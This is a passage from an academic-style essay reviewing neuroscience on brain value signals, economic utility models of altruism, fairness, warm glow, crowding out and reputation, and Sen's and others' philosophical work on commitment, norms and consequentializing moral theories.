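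Brain imaging has produced similar evidence in humans. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, concluded from a meta-analysis of such studies that one part of the orbitofrontal and neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the main area that represents value on a common scale. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, question the idea of a common scale, but they report that these regions respond to the value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one study, activity there followed the rate at which participants traded money for looking at attractive faces. Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, argued that people's choices probably depend on these signals, rather than merely looking as if they did, because damage to the same areas disrupts such decisions.

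### The case against a common signal

Hayden and Niv accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with value. They doubt that this activity represents value, because researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value, as attention and the vigour of an animal's movements do. In an experiment with only three juices, neurons that merely identified the juice would sometimes happen to respond most to the best one and least to the worst. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some neurons become less active as value rises, and the activity of most is unrelated to value.

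They also cite a 1999 study by Tremblay and Schultz, in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Such a response looks more like the result of a comparison than a value that goes into one. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found more stable responses, but think most studies show that responses depend on the alternatives.

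Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, they should respond the same way to two symbols that each promise 0.1 ml of juice and to a different symbol that promises 0.2 ml. Attention or recognition of a particular symbol could not easily explain that result. The test is fair even if the second 0.1 ml is worth less than the first, because the total is the same either way. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run it.

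They suggest that people and animals often learn directly what to do, without learning what each option is worth. For example, an animal might have four levers that deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It becomes more likely to press a lever again when the result is better than expected, and less likely when the result is worse. Eventually it may always press the third lever. Its tendencies to press the four levers are then 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but its tendencies no longer reflect that the fourth lever is as good as the third and better than the first.

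People sometimes choose as this theory predicts. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to take the punishing option, which they had learned to choose, over the rewarding one, which they had learned to avoid. Someone who valued every option on one fixed scale would not do this, but someone who had recorded each option's value relative to the other in its pair might, so the result does not rule out numerical values altogether.

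### Replies and recent results

Sripada's main reply is that an animal that learns directly what to do still needs some measure of how well things went, to decide which tendencies to strengthen. This measure must combine rewards as different as food and safety. He concludes that such an animal uses a common currency while learning, even if it doesn't consult one when it chooses. The common scale he defends is different from the one Hayden and Niv attacked, which was supposed to let the brain compare options at the moment of choice.

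He also concedes that people who use shortcuts, such as comparing flats only by rent, do not choose directly by overall value. He thinks value still matters because people learn which shortcuts are worth using. He calls the evidence on this "certainly not decisive".

Sripada also separates the brain studies from the theorems by arguing that people could have a single value signal and still choose inconsistently, just as the animal with four levers could choose consistently without one. Suppose employers like two job candidates about equally, one for her personality and the other for her work ethic. If a third candidate very similar to the first applies, she draws employers mainly away from the first, so the second becomes more popular than the first. No fixed utilities predict this change. It is predicted by a model in which attention shifts between the two qualities while the brain adds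 up each candidate's advantages on a single scale, because the two similar candidates split the advantage whenever attention is on personality.

Experiments that interfere with the brain give stronger evidence than correlations, but their results conflict. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, reports that electrical stimulation of monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex while one option was on display biased them towards the other. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison without altering the values of the offers. But animals with damage to the region can still learn which objects bring rewards. Barack describes a rival theory in which the region represents the structure of the current task, such as which rule is in force, and value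 is at most one part of that structure.

*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that inactivating the medial part of the region did not affect economic choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that several other regions also carry value signals, and that interfering with those regions affects decisions too. There is therefore better evidence that activity in these areas influences choice than that any one of them contains a scale on which people compare everything.

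Studies from the past year have not resolved the dispute. *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions* (2026) found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex followed the value of whatever participants were about to do, whether accepting an option or exploring further. The authors suggest that this area has a general role in encoding decision value. But a systematic review from August 2026, *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, still describes it as an open question whether people must always compute an integrated value to make a choice.

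Even a common signal might not show what a person wants. *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice* (2025) compared patients with anorexia and healthy people as they chose between foods. The two groups valued the foods very differently. In both, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was weakly related to how much the person valued the food, and the researchers found no group difference in that relationship.

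## Money, altruism and fairness in one utility function

Mises kept health and honour outside the calculation in money and expected people to weigh them directly. Later economists have often put such motives inside the utility function, as further terms next to a person's own money. In the simplest version, a person gives a fixed weight w to someone else's gains:

utility = own money + w × the other person's money.

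Let w be the weight a person puts on each dollar the other person gets, relative to a dollar of her own. If her w is 0, she cares only about her own money. If it is 0.5, she will give up a dollar whenever that brings the other person more than two. An economist can estimate w from some of her choices and use it to predict others only if it stays the same from one choice to the next.

### Dividing tokens at different prices

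Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people's generosity is consistent enough for a utility function to describe it. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. In one task, a student divided 60 tokens, each worth one point to her if she kept it and two points to the other student if she passed it. A point was worth 10 cents. The number of tokens and their values varied over eight tasks (eleven in one session), so giving was sometimes cheap and sometimes expensive. The experimenters then picked one task at random and paid both students according to that division.

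GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, is a test for contradictions between choices. Suppose a student divides 40 tokens in two tasks like this:

| | Keeps | Passes | Her points | Other's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept tokens worth 3, passed tokens worth 1 | 8 | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| Kept tokens worth 1, passed tokens worth 3 | 36 | 4 | 36 | 12 |

In the first task she could have had 36 points for herself and 28 for the other student, which is better for the other student than what she chose in the second task and no worse for her. In the second task she could have had 24 and 48, which is also better for the other student than what she chose in the first task and no worse for her. So in each task she turned down an option better than the one she chose in the other. No utility function that rises with both people's money could produce both choices.

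Only 18 of the 176 students contradicted themselves. For 14 of these, the slightest change in a choice would have removed the contradiction, and Andreoni and Miller counted only three as serious cases. In their simulations, people who chose at random usually failed the test, 78% of them on eight tasks and 95% on eleven.

Some students followed very simple rules. Forty kept everything, 25 always equalised the two payments, and 11 gave each token to whoever would earn more from it. If s is the student's own payment and o the other's, the functions s, min(s, o) and s + o describe these groups exactly. Together they make up 43% of the students. Andreoni and Miller assigned the others to whichever of the three rules their choices came closest to, and fitted a more flexible function to each group:

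utility = (a·sʳ + (1 − a)·oʳ)^(1/r).

Here a is the weight on one's own payment, and r determines how readily a person accepts a lower payment to one of the two people in exchange for a higher payment to the other. Among the students, a was 0.76 in the nearly selfish group, 0.65 in the group that divided the money close to equally, and 0.58 in the group that mostly gave tokens to the person for whom they were worth more.

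Andreoni and Miller concluded that "altruism is rational", by which they meant that it is consistent. The students' motives could still have been anything from sympathy to a wish to look decent, just as two councils with different concerns could assign the same utilities to a waterfall.

The 34 students in the last session also did another task. The experimenters fixed an unequal division, such as 10 tokens for the student and 130 for the other person, and let the student choose how much each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. At 10 cents, she would get $1 and the other person $13; at 6 cents, they would get 60 cents and $7.80. Most students always chose the full value, but eight cut it at least once, usually when they were getting less than the other person, so a utility function that rises with both people's money cannot describe those eight.

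### Disliking unequal shares

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a function for people like these eight. In the version for two people, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), write the utility of someone who gets x while the other person gets y as

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person's utility falls by α for each dollar she is behind someone else and by β for each dollar she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead, so β is no greater than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead.

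They applied the function to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who accepts $2 gets $6 less than the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her and refusing is worth 0. She refuses if α is more than one third. With an α of 0.75 she would refuse anything below $3. She would accept half whatever her α, because the two then get the same amount.

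This fits people's behavior much better than the assumption that they care only about money, under which a responder would accept a single cent. In the experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected, which included 875 offers from several countries, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the total, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. A proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half because he prefers an equal split. One with a lower β offers just enough to avoid a refusal, so a selfish proposer may look fair.

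The theory does best with a market game that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. Nine sellers each offered a share of the gains to one buyer, who could take the highest offer or refuse. Within about six rounds the buyer was getting practically everything. Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts this result whatever the sellers' α and β, so it doesn't show that the players had stopped caring about fairness. A responder in the ultimatum game can make the payments equal by refusing, but a seller can't do so by holding out for a fair price, because another seller makes the deal and he ends up with nothing. The same weights therefore lead to equal shares in the ultimatum game and very unequal shares in the market game.

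Fehr and Schmidt later explained that they had wanted a simple theory with quantitative, testable predictions. Some of these predictions are wrong. If someone can give away part of $10, keeping x dollars of it (at least half) is worth x(1 − 2β) + 10β to her. The theory therefore predicts that she will keep everything if her β is below 0.5 and give exactly half if it is above 0.5. Only someone whose β is exactly 0.5 could give $2, yet Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that a fair number of people in such experiments give amounts between nothing and half. The theory also fails to predict the choices of the 11 students who gave every token to whoever earned more from it. When the other person earned more, these students left themselves with nothing and the other person well ahead, and no permitted α and β would lead anyone to do that.

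Fehr and Schmidt thought intentions mattered but also left them out because theories that include them are much harder to apply. A responder who refuses an offer of $2 may dislike the unequal split or resent the person who proposed it, but the function doesn't distinguish between these motives.

### The value of having given

Both functions so far depend only on who ends up with how much. A food bank donor who cares only about her own consumption and the food bank's income should therefore not care whether its money comes from her or from someone else. Suppose she gives $50 a year, and the government then taxes her $20 and passes it to the same food bank. She will cut her gift to $30, which leaves her and the food bank exactly where they were before. Andreoni also showed that in a large economy full of such donors, the share of people who give would shrink towards zero, because almost everyone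 would leave it to others. That is hard to reconcile with the millions who give to the Red Cross.

To explain this, Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, added the person's own gift as a separate term:

U = U(own consumption, total gifts, own gift).

He called the value of the last term "warm glow". The donor in the example now loses some of that glow by cutting her gift, so she might cut it only to $40, and the food bank gains $10 from the tax. She would give less herself only if something made up for the loss.

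The name "warm glow" suggests that a donor gives for a pleasant feeling, as a hedonist would expect, but the term in her utility function is compatible with other motives. Someone who believes she owes the poor a tenth of her income also cares whether the money comes from her, even if she feels nothing when she pays. Andreoni listed guilt and social pressure alongside sympathy and warm glow. Batson's experiments on empathy tested hedonistic explanations and counted against several of them.

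It is also unclear how much weight the warm-glow term should have. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie varied how much others gave to a charity in an experiment. As others gave more, each further dollar from them displaced less of the participants' own giving, as Andreoni's mixed model implies. But warm glow was weak, and concern for what the charity achieved explained most of the participants' giving.

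### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, found behaviour that is harder to describe with fixed weights. Participants chose between A and B for themselves and an anonymous other person. The chooser's payment comes first in each pair:

| | Conflicting interests | Matching interests |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 and $1 | $6 and $5 |
| B | $5 and $5 | $5 and $1 |

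When participants knew that their interests conflicted with the other person's, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the other person could have four more. Another group knew only that they were equally likely to be playing this game or one in which interests did not conflict, and they could click a button to find out for free. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% did not click, and that most of those chose A. Among all participants in this group whose interests did conflict, only 37% chose B.

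A fixed weight w on the other person's money cannot explain the change. Someone who knows that her interests conflict with the other person's prefers B if 5 + 5w is more than 6 + w, that is, if w is above one quarter. If she doesn't know, taking A without clicking gives her an expected 6 + 3w. Clicking and then choosing the better option gives her an expected 5.5 + 5w, which is higher under the same condition. So anyone generous enough to choose B in the first group should have clicked in the second. Fehr and Schmidt's function gives the same result, with a β above 0.2 as the condition for both. About 74% of the second group should therefore have clicked, but only 56% did.

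Participants may have found clicking a nuisance or worried about what the experimenters would think. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, replaced the button with two folders, one of which revealed the other person's payments. Opening either took the same effort, and the experimenters could not tell who had done what. The experiment had only 54 students, but the share choosing B fell even more, from 78% with full knowledge to 22% when they could choose whether to find out.

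In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review of the work since then, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that 1,492 of 3,332 people in 14 studies (45%) stayed ignorant. The share ranged from 16% to 73%. Fewer people stay ignorant when learning the truth is the default, and several studies found no effect, including some in Norway and some with donations. Some participants also seem to have been inattentive rather than evasive. Even so, the default should not matter to a person who puts a fixed weight on other people's money, since her reason for wanting to know does not depend on it.

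Another explanation, which Spiekermann discusses, is that some participants accept a norm of fairness that applies only when they know what their act will do. On this view, their wish to be fair is real but limited. It still isn't a fixed weight on the other person's money, because clicking to reveal the outcomes can bring it into effect.

### Adding an option to take

John List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, changed the options rather than the information. Two people each had $5, and one of them got another $5 that he could share or keep. Of those who could only give, 71% gave something. In a second group, who could also take up to $1 from the other person, only 35% gave anything. When participants could take the other person's whole $5, 10% gave.

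If someone gives a dollar because he prefers the result to keeping everything, he should have no interest in the chance to take a dollar, since taking moves the payments further in the direction he has already rejected. He could switch from giving to taking and still rank the final payments consistently only if he preferred both giving and taking to doing neither. It would be odd for half of all givers to have that preference.

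Perhaps the participants took the new option as a hint that the other person had no firm right to the $5. Cappelen and colleagues (2013), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, tested this with adults from the general population in Denmark. They made it clear who was entitled to what, and the option to take still reduced giving. They suggested that people give partly to show that they are not entirely selfish, or to follow a norm that depends on the options. Keeping everything is the meanest choice when a person can only give between nothing and $5, but it looks moderate when he can also take.

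### When a payment weakens another motive

A function with separate terms for money and duty also suggests that the two add up. If so, paying someone to do something they already have a moral reason to do should not make them less likely to do it. But motives may interact. Fehr and Fischbacher argued in *Why social preferences matter* (2002) that a concern for fairness strongly affects how material incentives work. In two well-known field studies, money appeared to weaken the moral motive, an effect called crowding out.

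In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. Some parents regularly came late, which forced a teacher to stay on. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, the number of late parents at these centres roughly doubled, with no similar rise at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late just as often.

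Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation without guilt, in which parents did not know before the fine what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared losing the child's place. When the fine was set at 10 shekels, they could infer that the centre would do nothing worse. Either explanation can account for what happened after the fine ended, because parents would still remember the price and how mild the penalty had been.

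Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked 305 residents of central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community. About 51% said yes. The share fell to about 25% when the interviewers added that the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident compensation. The amount offered ranged from $2,175 to $6,525 a year, depending on the version of the question.

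Here, too, the money could have carried information, since a generous offer might suggest that the store was dangerous. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, only about 6% of respondents saw a connection between the compensation and the risk. That makes the explanation less likely, though people do not always know what has influenced them. The residents were also only answering a survey, so they could say they couldn't be bought without giving up any money.

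*Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* (Holmås and colleagues, 2010) offers some evidence from real decisions that fines can crowd out concern for others. In Norway, patients who were ready to leave hospital stayed longer where hospitals could fine local care providers for failing to take them. The fines were not assigned at random, so other differences between the places might explain part of this. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviewed fifty experiments and found many cases of crowding out, but also some in which an incentive strengthened people's concern for others.

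### Paying for blood

Much of this debate goes back to Richard Titmuss, who argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood would reduce both its quantity and its quality. He thought that donors who gave out of a sense of community would lose their reason for giving, and that people who needed the money would have a motive to hide an illness. His evidence came mainly from comparing Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many were paid, but the two countries also differed in many other ways.

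Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested how payment affects people's willingness to become blood donors. They invited 262 Swedish students to take the health examination required of new donors. They offered some students no payment, some about $7, and some a choice between keeping the $7 and giving it to charity. Among the women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered payment, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity. The payment had no clear effect on the men. Each group contained only about fifty women, so these percentages are rough.

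Larger trials have mostly found the opposite. In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Lacetera, Macis and Slonim studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, some of which offered small gifts. The gifts attracted more donors, especially when they were worth more, and the share of people whose blood the Red Cross could not accept did not rise. Some of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive. In *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the same economists randomly offered people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. People were more likely to donate when the card was worth more, and the cards did not make them less likely to donate in the long run, when there was no reward.

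For *Blood donations and incentives* (2020), Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer offered rewards to some of more than 10,000 previous donors in Switzerland. A lottery ticket increased donations, especially among those who had donated less often, while a free cholesterol test made no noticeable difference. A meta-analysis by Niza, Tung and Marteau, *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (2013), found no reliable effect of financial incentives in either direction, but it combined only a few rather different studies.

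The trials do not directly contradict Mellström and Johannesson. They mostly involved people who already gave blood, and a gift card or lottery ticket may seem more like thanks than wages. Still, trials of this size make Titmuss's general claim about quantity hard to maintain. Payment also does not seem to damage moral motives in general. In Sweden, Campos-Mercade and colleagues found in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021) that an offer of about $24 raised the vaccination rate by about four percentage points. Schneider and colleagues followed the same people in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (2023) and found no harm to their later vaccination, trust or moral attitudes.

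### Reputation as a further term

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, offered a way to keep a single function despite crowding out. In their model a person cares about the good she does, the money and the cost to her, and also about what her act leads others to believe about her motives. In simplified form,

utility = value of doing good + value of the payment − cost + value of reputation.

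The weights are fixed, but payment can change the reputation a person gets from an act, because that reputation depends on who else is doing it and why.

Suppose that in a village of 100 people, giving blood lowers a donor's utility by 5. Thirty villagers are public-spirited, meaning they value the good they do at 2 and don't care about money. Another 20 care only about money and reputation, and the other 50 cannot donate. Donors also gain a reputation for being public-spirited, worth 4 times the difference between the share of public-spirited people among donors and their share among everyone else. Without payment, only the thirty donate. Donating then proves that a person is public-spirited, so the reputation is worth the full 4. Each of the thirty gets 2 − 5 + 4 = 1, more than the 0 they would get by not donating. One of the 20 would get 4 − 5 = −1, so they don't donate.

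Now the hospital offers a payment that the 20 value at 8, so they all come. If the 30 public-spirited villagers also came, they would make up only 60% of the donors. The reputation would then be worth 2.4, and each of the 30 would get 2 − 5 + 2.4 = −0.6. They stay at home, and the number of donors falls from 30 to 20, although nobody's weights have changed and the 30 still value the good they would do at 2.

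If donors could give blood in secret, they would have no reputation to lose. In the village, nobody would then donate without payment, and payment would bring in the same 20 people, so it would raise donations in secret and lower them in public. Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009), in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, tested for such a difference in an experiment where people earned money for a charity by pressing keys on a keyboard. Some were also paid themselves, and some had to tell the other participants how they had done. Payment increased effort less in public than in private, as the model predicts. The Swedish women who agreed again once they could give their $7 to charity also fit the model, since a donor who gives the money away shows that she did not come for it.

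Concern for reputation could also explain List's result, if keeping everything makes a worse impression when it is the meanest option available. Spiekermann describes another experiment, by Ockenfels and Werner, with 701 members of the public recruited through a German newspaper. Participants shared either 1,000 or 3,000 euros with a stranger. Some who had 3,000 gave exactly 500, half of the smaller sum. 2.6% did this when the stranger would learn the true sum, and 7.6% when he would not. Few people gave this amount, but it is hard to see why anyone would give exactly 500 out of 3,000 except to look fair.

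### What such a model would forbid

Larson and Capra's students could not gain or lose a reputation with the experimenters, and the other participants did not know who they were. They still avoided learning how their choices would affect others. A defender of the model can say that people also care what their acts reveal to themselves, a possibility that Bénabou and Tirole allow for. Dana, Weber and Kuang likewise concluded that many people dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or to others. But if people always observe their own acts, making an act secret no longer tests the model, and a defender could treat every unexplained act of generosity or evasion as a signal to oneself.

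The idea of self-image rules out some behaviour, as long as economists specify in advance what would count as an excuse. If people stay ignorant because ignorance excuses them, they should seek information when it no longer does. Grossman and Hua report that participants do seek it in such cases, even when ignorance is the default. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the idea more directly by adding conditions that removed any concern about image while changing little else. If image were the whole explanation, nobody should avoid information in those conditions. In their 2023 article, with 6,421 participants, they concluded that image plays a part, but a much smaller one than earlier work had suggested.

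Other extensions of the function rule out less behavior. Andreoni and Miller suggested that preferences might be consistent within any given setting but shift as its features change, including how anonymous people are and how the experimenter describes the choice. They left it to later research to find out how preferences shift. Until someone does, an economist can assign participants different weights in each of List's games, and then nothing they do in one game counts against a prediction about another. An interpreter who splits Maurice's options without limit gains the same freedom.

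Bénabou and Tirole's function adds up motives in a single number, but it needs at least two that are not means to each other, so it gives the idea of a single end less support than it might seem to. It does not reduce moral conduct to the pursuit of a good name, because donating blood shows that someone is public-spirited only if some people really are, and donate partly for that reason. If everyone wanted only the reputation, and everyone knew it, donating would not earn one.

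It also implies that a large enough payment will outweigh the loss of reputation for anyone who cares about money, as long as the value of extra money to her doesn't level off too soon. The Swiss survey tested only a small range of payments. Interviewers made a higher offer to everyone who had refused the first, up to $8,700 a year for those who had turned down $6,525, and only one person changed their mind.

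## Duties and commitments that do not act as weights

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the wish to do good has a fixed weight, so a large enough payment will usually outweigh it. But people often describe a duty as ruling out an act whatever the payment. A judge who turns down a bribe, for example, might say that she would have refused any amount. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that economists could not account for such conduct because they used a single ranking to describe a person's interests, welfare and choices.

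### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. In sympathy, another person's fate affects one's own welfare, as when someone feels sick on learning that prisoners are being tortured. If the news does not make her any worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen defined a committed act as one that a person expects to leave her with less welfare than another act open to her. He also included acts of duty that happen to be best for her welfare, provided she would have done the same if they were not.

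Sen called action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, since a sympathetic person is pleased when others are. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that such a person need not be aiming at her own welfare, because feeling better may be only a side effect of helping. He concludes that the two motives differ in the person's reason for acting, not in how much welfare she expects to gain.

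Sen illustrated the distinction with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. Sen thought this reply would be right if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he could then enjoy seeing his friend with the large one. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple only because manners required it, and that he expected his friend to follow the same rule.

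The boy's anger has other possible explanations. He may have looked forward to the pleasure of being generous, which Andreoni calls warm glow, and his friend took that chance away. *Sen's Apples* treats the example as a case of following a social norm, and people can resent a breach of a norm even when the breach does them no harm. So the story illustrates the distinction but doesn't prove that the boy was committed.

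Commitment in this sense is compatible with having a utility function, as is the doctor's duty to her patients. Pauer-Studer (2007) explains in *Instrumental Rationality Versus Practical Reason* that Sen distinguishes maximising in general, which leaves open what a person maximises, from maximising one's own advantage, and that commitment conflicts only with maximising one's own advantage.

### The last apple

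Sen later presented a case that is harder to fit into a utility function. A dinner guest would like an apple, but if the bowl holds only one, she leaves it because taking the last one would be rude. If the bowl holds two, she takes one.

| The bowl holds | Her options | She chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One apple | nothing (x), the apple (y) | x |
| Two apples | nothing (x), an apple (y), the other apple (z) | y |

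Adding z reverses the guest's choice between x and y, although she does not take z. This violates contraction consistency, or condition α. Under this condition, a person who chooses an option from a menu must also choose it from any smaller menu that includes it. No utility function over x, y and z can represent the guest's choices, because choosing y from the three options requires u(y) to be at least as high as u(x), while choosing x from the two requires u(x) to be higher than u(y).

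A new option can also change a choice by giving the chooser information, as in another of Sen's examples. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) describes how an ordinary ranking of consequences can handle this case. The visitor learns from the offer of cocaine what kind of house it is, so "tea" no longer leads to the same possible consequences. The dinner guest learns nothing about y from the presence of z, and the apple would taste the same with or without z.

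Sen (1997) argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people's preferences may also depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads him to the most comfortable chair, but would not hurry to take it himself. The chair is the same in both cases, so a ranking of chairs cannot explain what he does.

### Two ways to describe good manners

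The usual reply is to treat taking the last apple and taking one of two as different outcomes, just as an interpreter might split Maurice's options. The guest might then give 3 to having an apple while another remains, 2 to having nothing, and 1 to having the last apple. She chooses the higher-ranked outcome both times, so her choices are consistent.

The reply works, but making it requires knowing about table manners. More generally, Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Broome's rule for splitting options implies the same thing.

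Sen preferred to leave the outcomes alone and treat the rule as a constraint. A person removes the options that the rule forbids, then takes the best of the rest. The guest always ranks having an apple above having nothing, but when there is only one apple, the rule forbids taking it, so the only remaining option is x, taking nothing.

Bossert and Suzumura formalized this idea. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each with a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. For the guest, the list has one pair, the menu with one apple and the apple itself. Her choices count as rational if there is a ranking on which she always takes the best option the norm allows.

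The theory places almost no limits on what a norm may forbid, which makes it as permissive as unlimited redescription. If a norm forbids everything on each menu except what the person chose, any conduct will pass. If the norm is fixed in advance, however, the theory can fail. Suppose the guest takes one of two apples but nothing from a bowl of three. The rule about last apples forbids nothing in either case, so her first choice implies that she ranks taking an apple above taking none, while her second implies the opposite, and no single ranking allows both.

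Sen showed that a theorist can always construct a ranking that gives the same choices as a constraint, if the ranking may change with the menu. He still thought the difference mattered for understanding the guest, since she does not dislike the last apple and would eat it with pleasure if her host put it on her plate. If she is following a constraint, we would also expect her to refuse even a better apple, whereas someone who merely minds being rude might take a sufficiently good one. An observer would have to offer her better and better apples to find out whether she was following a constraint.

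### Pettit and Hausman against Sen

In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen separated three assumptions that economists tend to treat as one. The first is that a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption. The second is that her only goal is her own welfare. The third is that she bases her choices only on her own goals. Sympathy violates the first assumption, and ordinary commitment violates the second. Sen thought that some commitments also violate the third.

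The philosopher Philip Pettit accepted that people have goals besides their own welfare, but in *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005) he rejected Sen's further claim that they can act on goals that are not their own. To explain an action, we ask what the agent was trying to achieve and how she believed she could achieve it. If she acts on someone else's goal, Pettit argued, she must have made it one of her own, at least temporarily. Otherwise it is mysterious how the goal could lead her to act.

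Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, replied that a person can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he gave the example of an airline passenger enjoying the sun in her window seat. Her neighbour asks her to pull down the blind so that he can see his screen to play a computer game. She does so, although she thinks the game is silly and that he would do better to read the news. She is helping him pursue a goal she does not share.

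Pettit could answer that she has another goal, that her neighbour should be able to do as he likes. But if she really had it, she would have a reason to walk down the aisle asking other passengers whether they wanted their blinds lowered. She feels no such reason, since she is following a rule about how to respond when somebody asks. Pettit's principle survives if we narrow the goal enough, for example to "that I now give way to this man's reasonable request", but then "goal" means little more than whatever explains what she did, which is roughly how Mises used "satisfaction". Pettit seems right that nothing can move an agent without becoming hers in some sense, but it does not follow that what moves her is a result she wants to bring about.

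In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, also from 2005, Hausman objected that Sen uses the word "preference" in too many senses, sometimes for what would benefit a person and sometimes for what she would choose. On Hausman's own account, a person's commitments have already shaped her preferences, so it makes no sense to say that she chooses against her preferences. He thought economists needed this single notion of preference because it connects beliefs and values to choices.

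Hausman and Sen agree that a person can prefer what is worse for her. But Hausman's ranking records only the result of her deliberation, not its structure. Sen wanted to keep some of that structure, so he suggested that people also rank possible rankings, as a smoker does when he wishes he enjoyed smoking less. A single ranking of cigarettes and abstinence does not show that wish, which would help predict whether the smoker will join a class to quit. Hausman can reply that the wish will show up in the smoker's preference between joining the class and staying away. Both men can then describe the smoker correctly, and Hausman's advice about the word "preference" looks sensible. The guest is still a difficult case for him, because he has to decide whether the last apple is a separate option before he can say what she prefers.

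### Moral theories rewritten as maximising theories

Philosophers have asked the same question about whole moral theories. According to traditional consequentialism, an act is right if no other available act has better consequences. Under a theory of duties, some acts may be wrong even when they have the best consequences. In *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), James Dreier suggested turning any theory of duties into a consequentialist one by counting whatever is important under that theory as part of the consequences.

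Suppose a theory forbids murder even to prevent murders, and an officer can stop two murders only by committing one herself. The theory forbids her to do it, but ranking outcomes by the number of murders would favor it, since one is fewer than two. To match the theory, the ranking has to put outcomes in which she commits a murder below those in which other people do. This ranking is agent-relative, meaning that it differs from person to person, because the two other murderers should each put their own crime at the bottom. If the theory also forbids her to commit one murder today to stop herself committing two tomorrow, the ranking must also place a murder she commits now below any number she commits later.

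In *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore argued that for every plausible theory of duties, some consequentialist theory permits exactly the same acts. He thought it was worth restating theories of duty in this form because many people find it hard to believe that a person could be required to prefer one outcome and also required to bring about a worse one. A theory that ranks outcomes separately for each person can avoid this conflict without requiring the officer to commit a murder.

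Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some moral theories cannot be rewritten as consequentialist ones. He thought "maximising the good" implied three conditions. The good must be the same for everyone, which excludes the officer's ranking. There can be no moral dilemmas in which every option is wrong. Finally, the theory's verdicts in different choices must be consistent with a single ranking of outcomes, a condition Brown called dominance.

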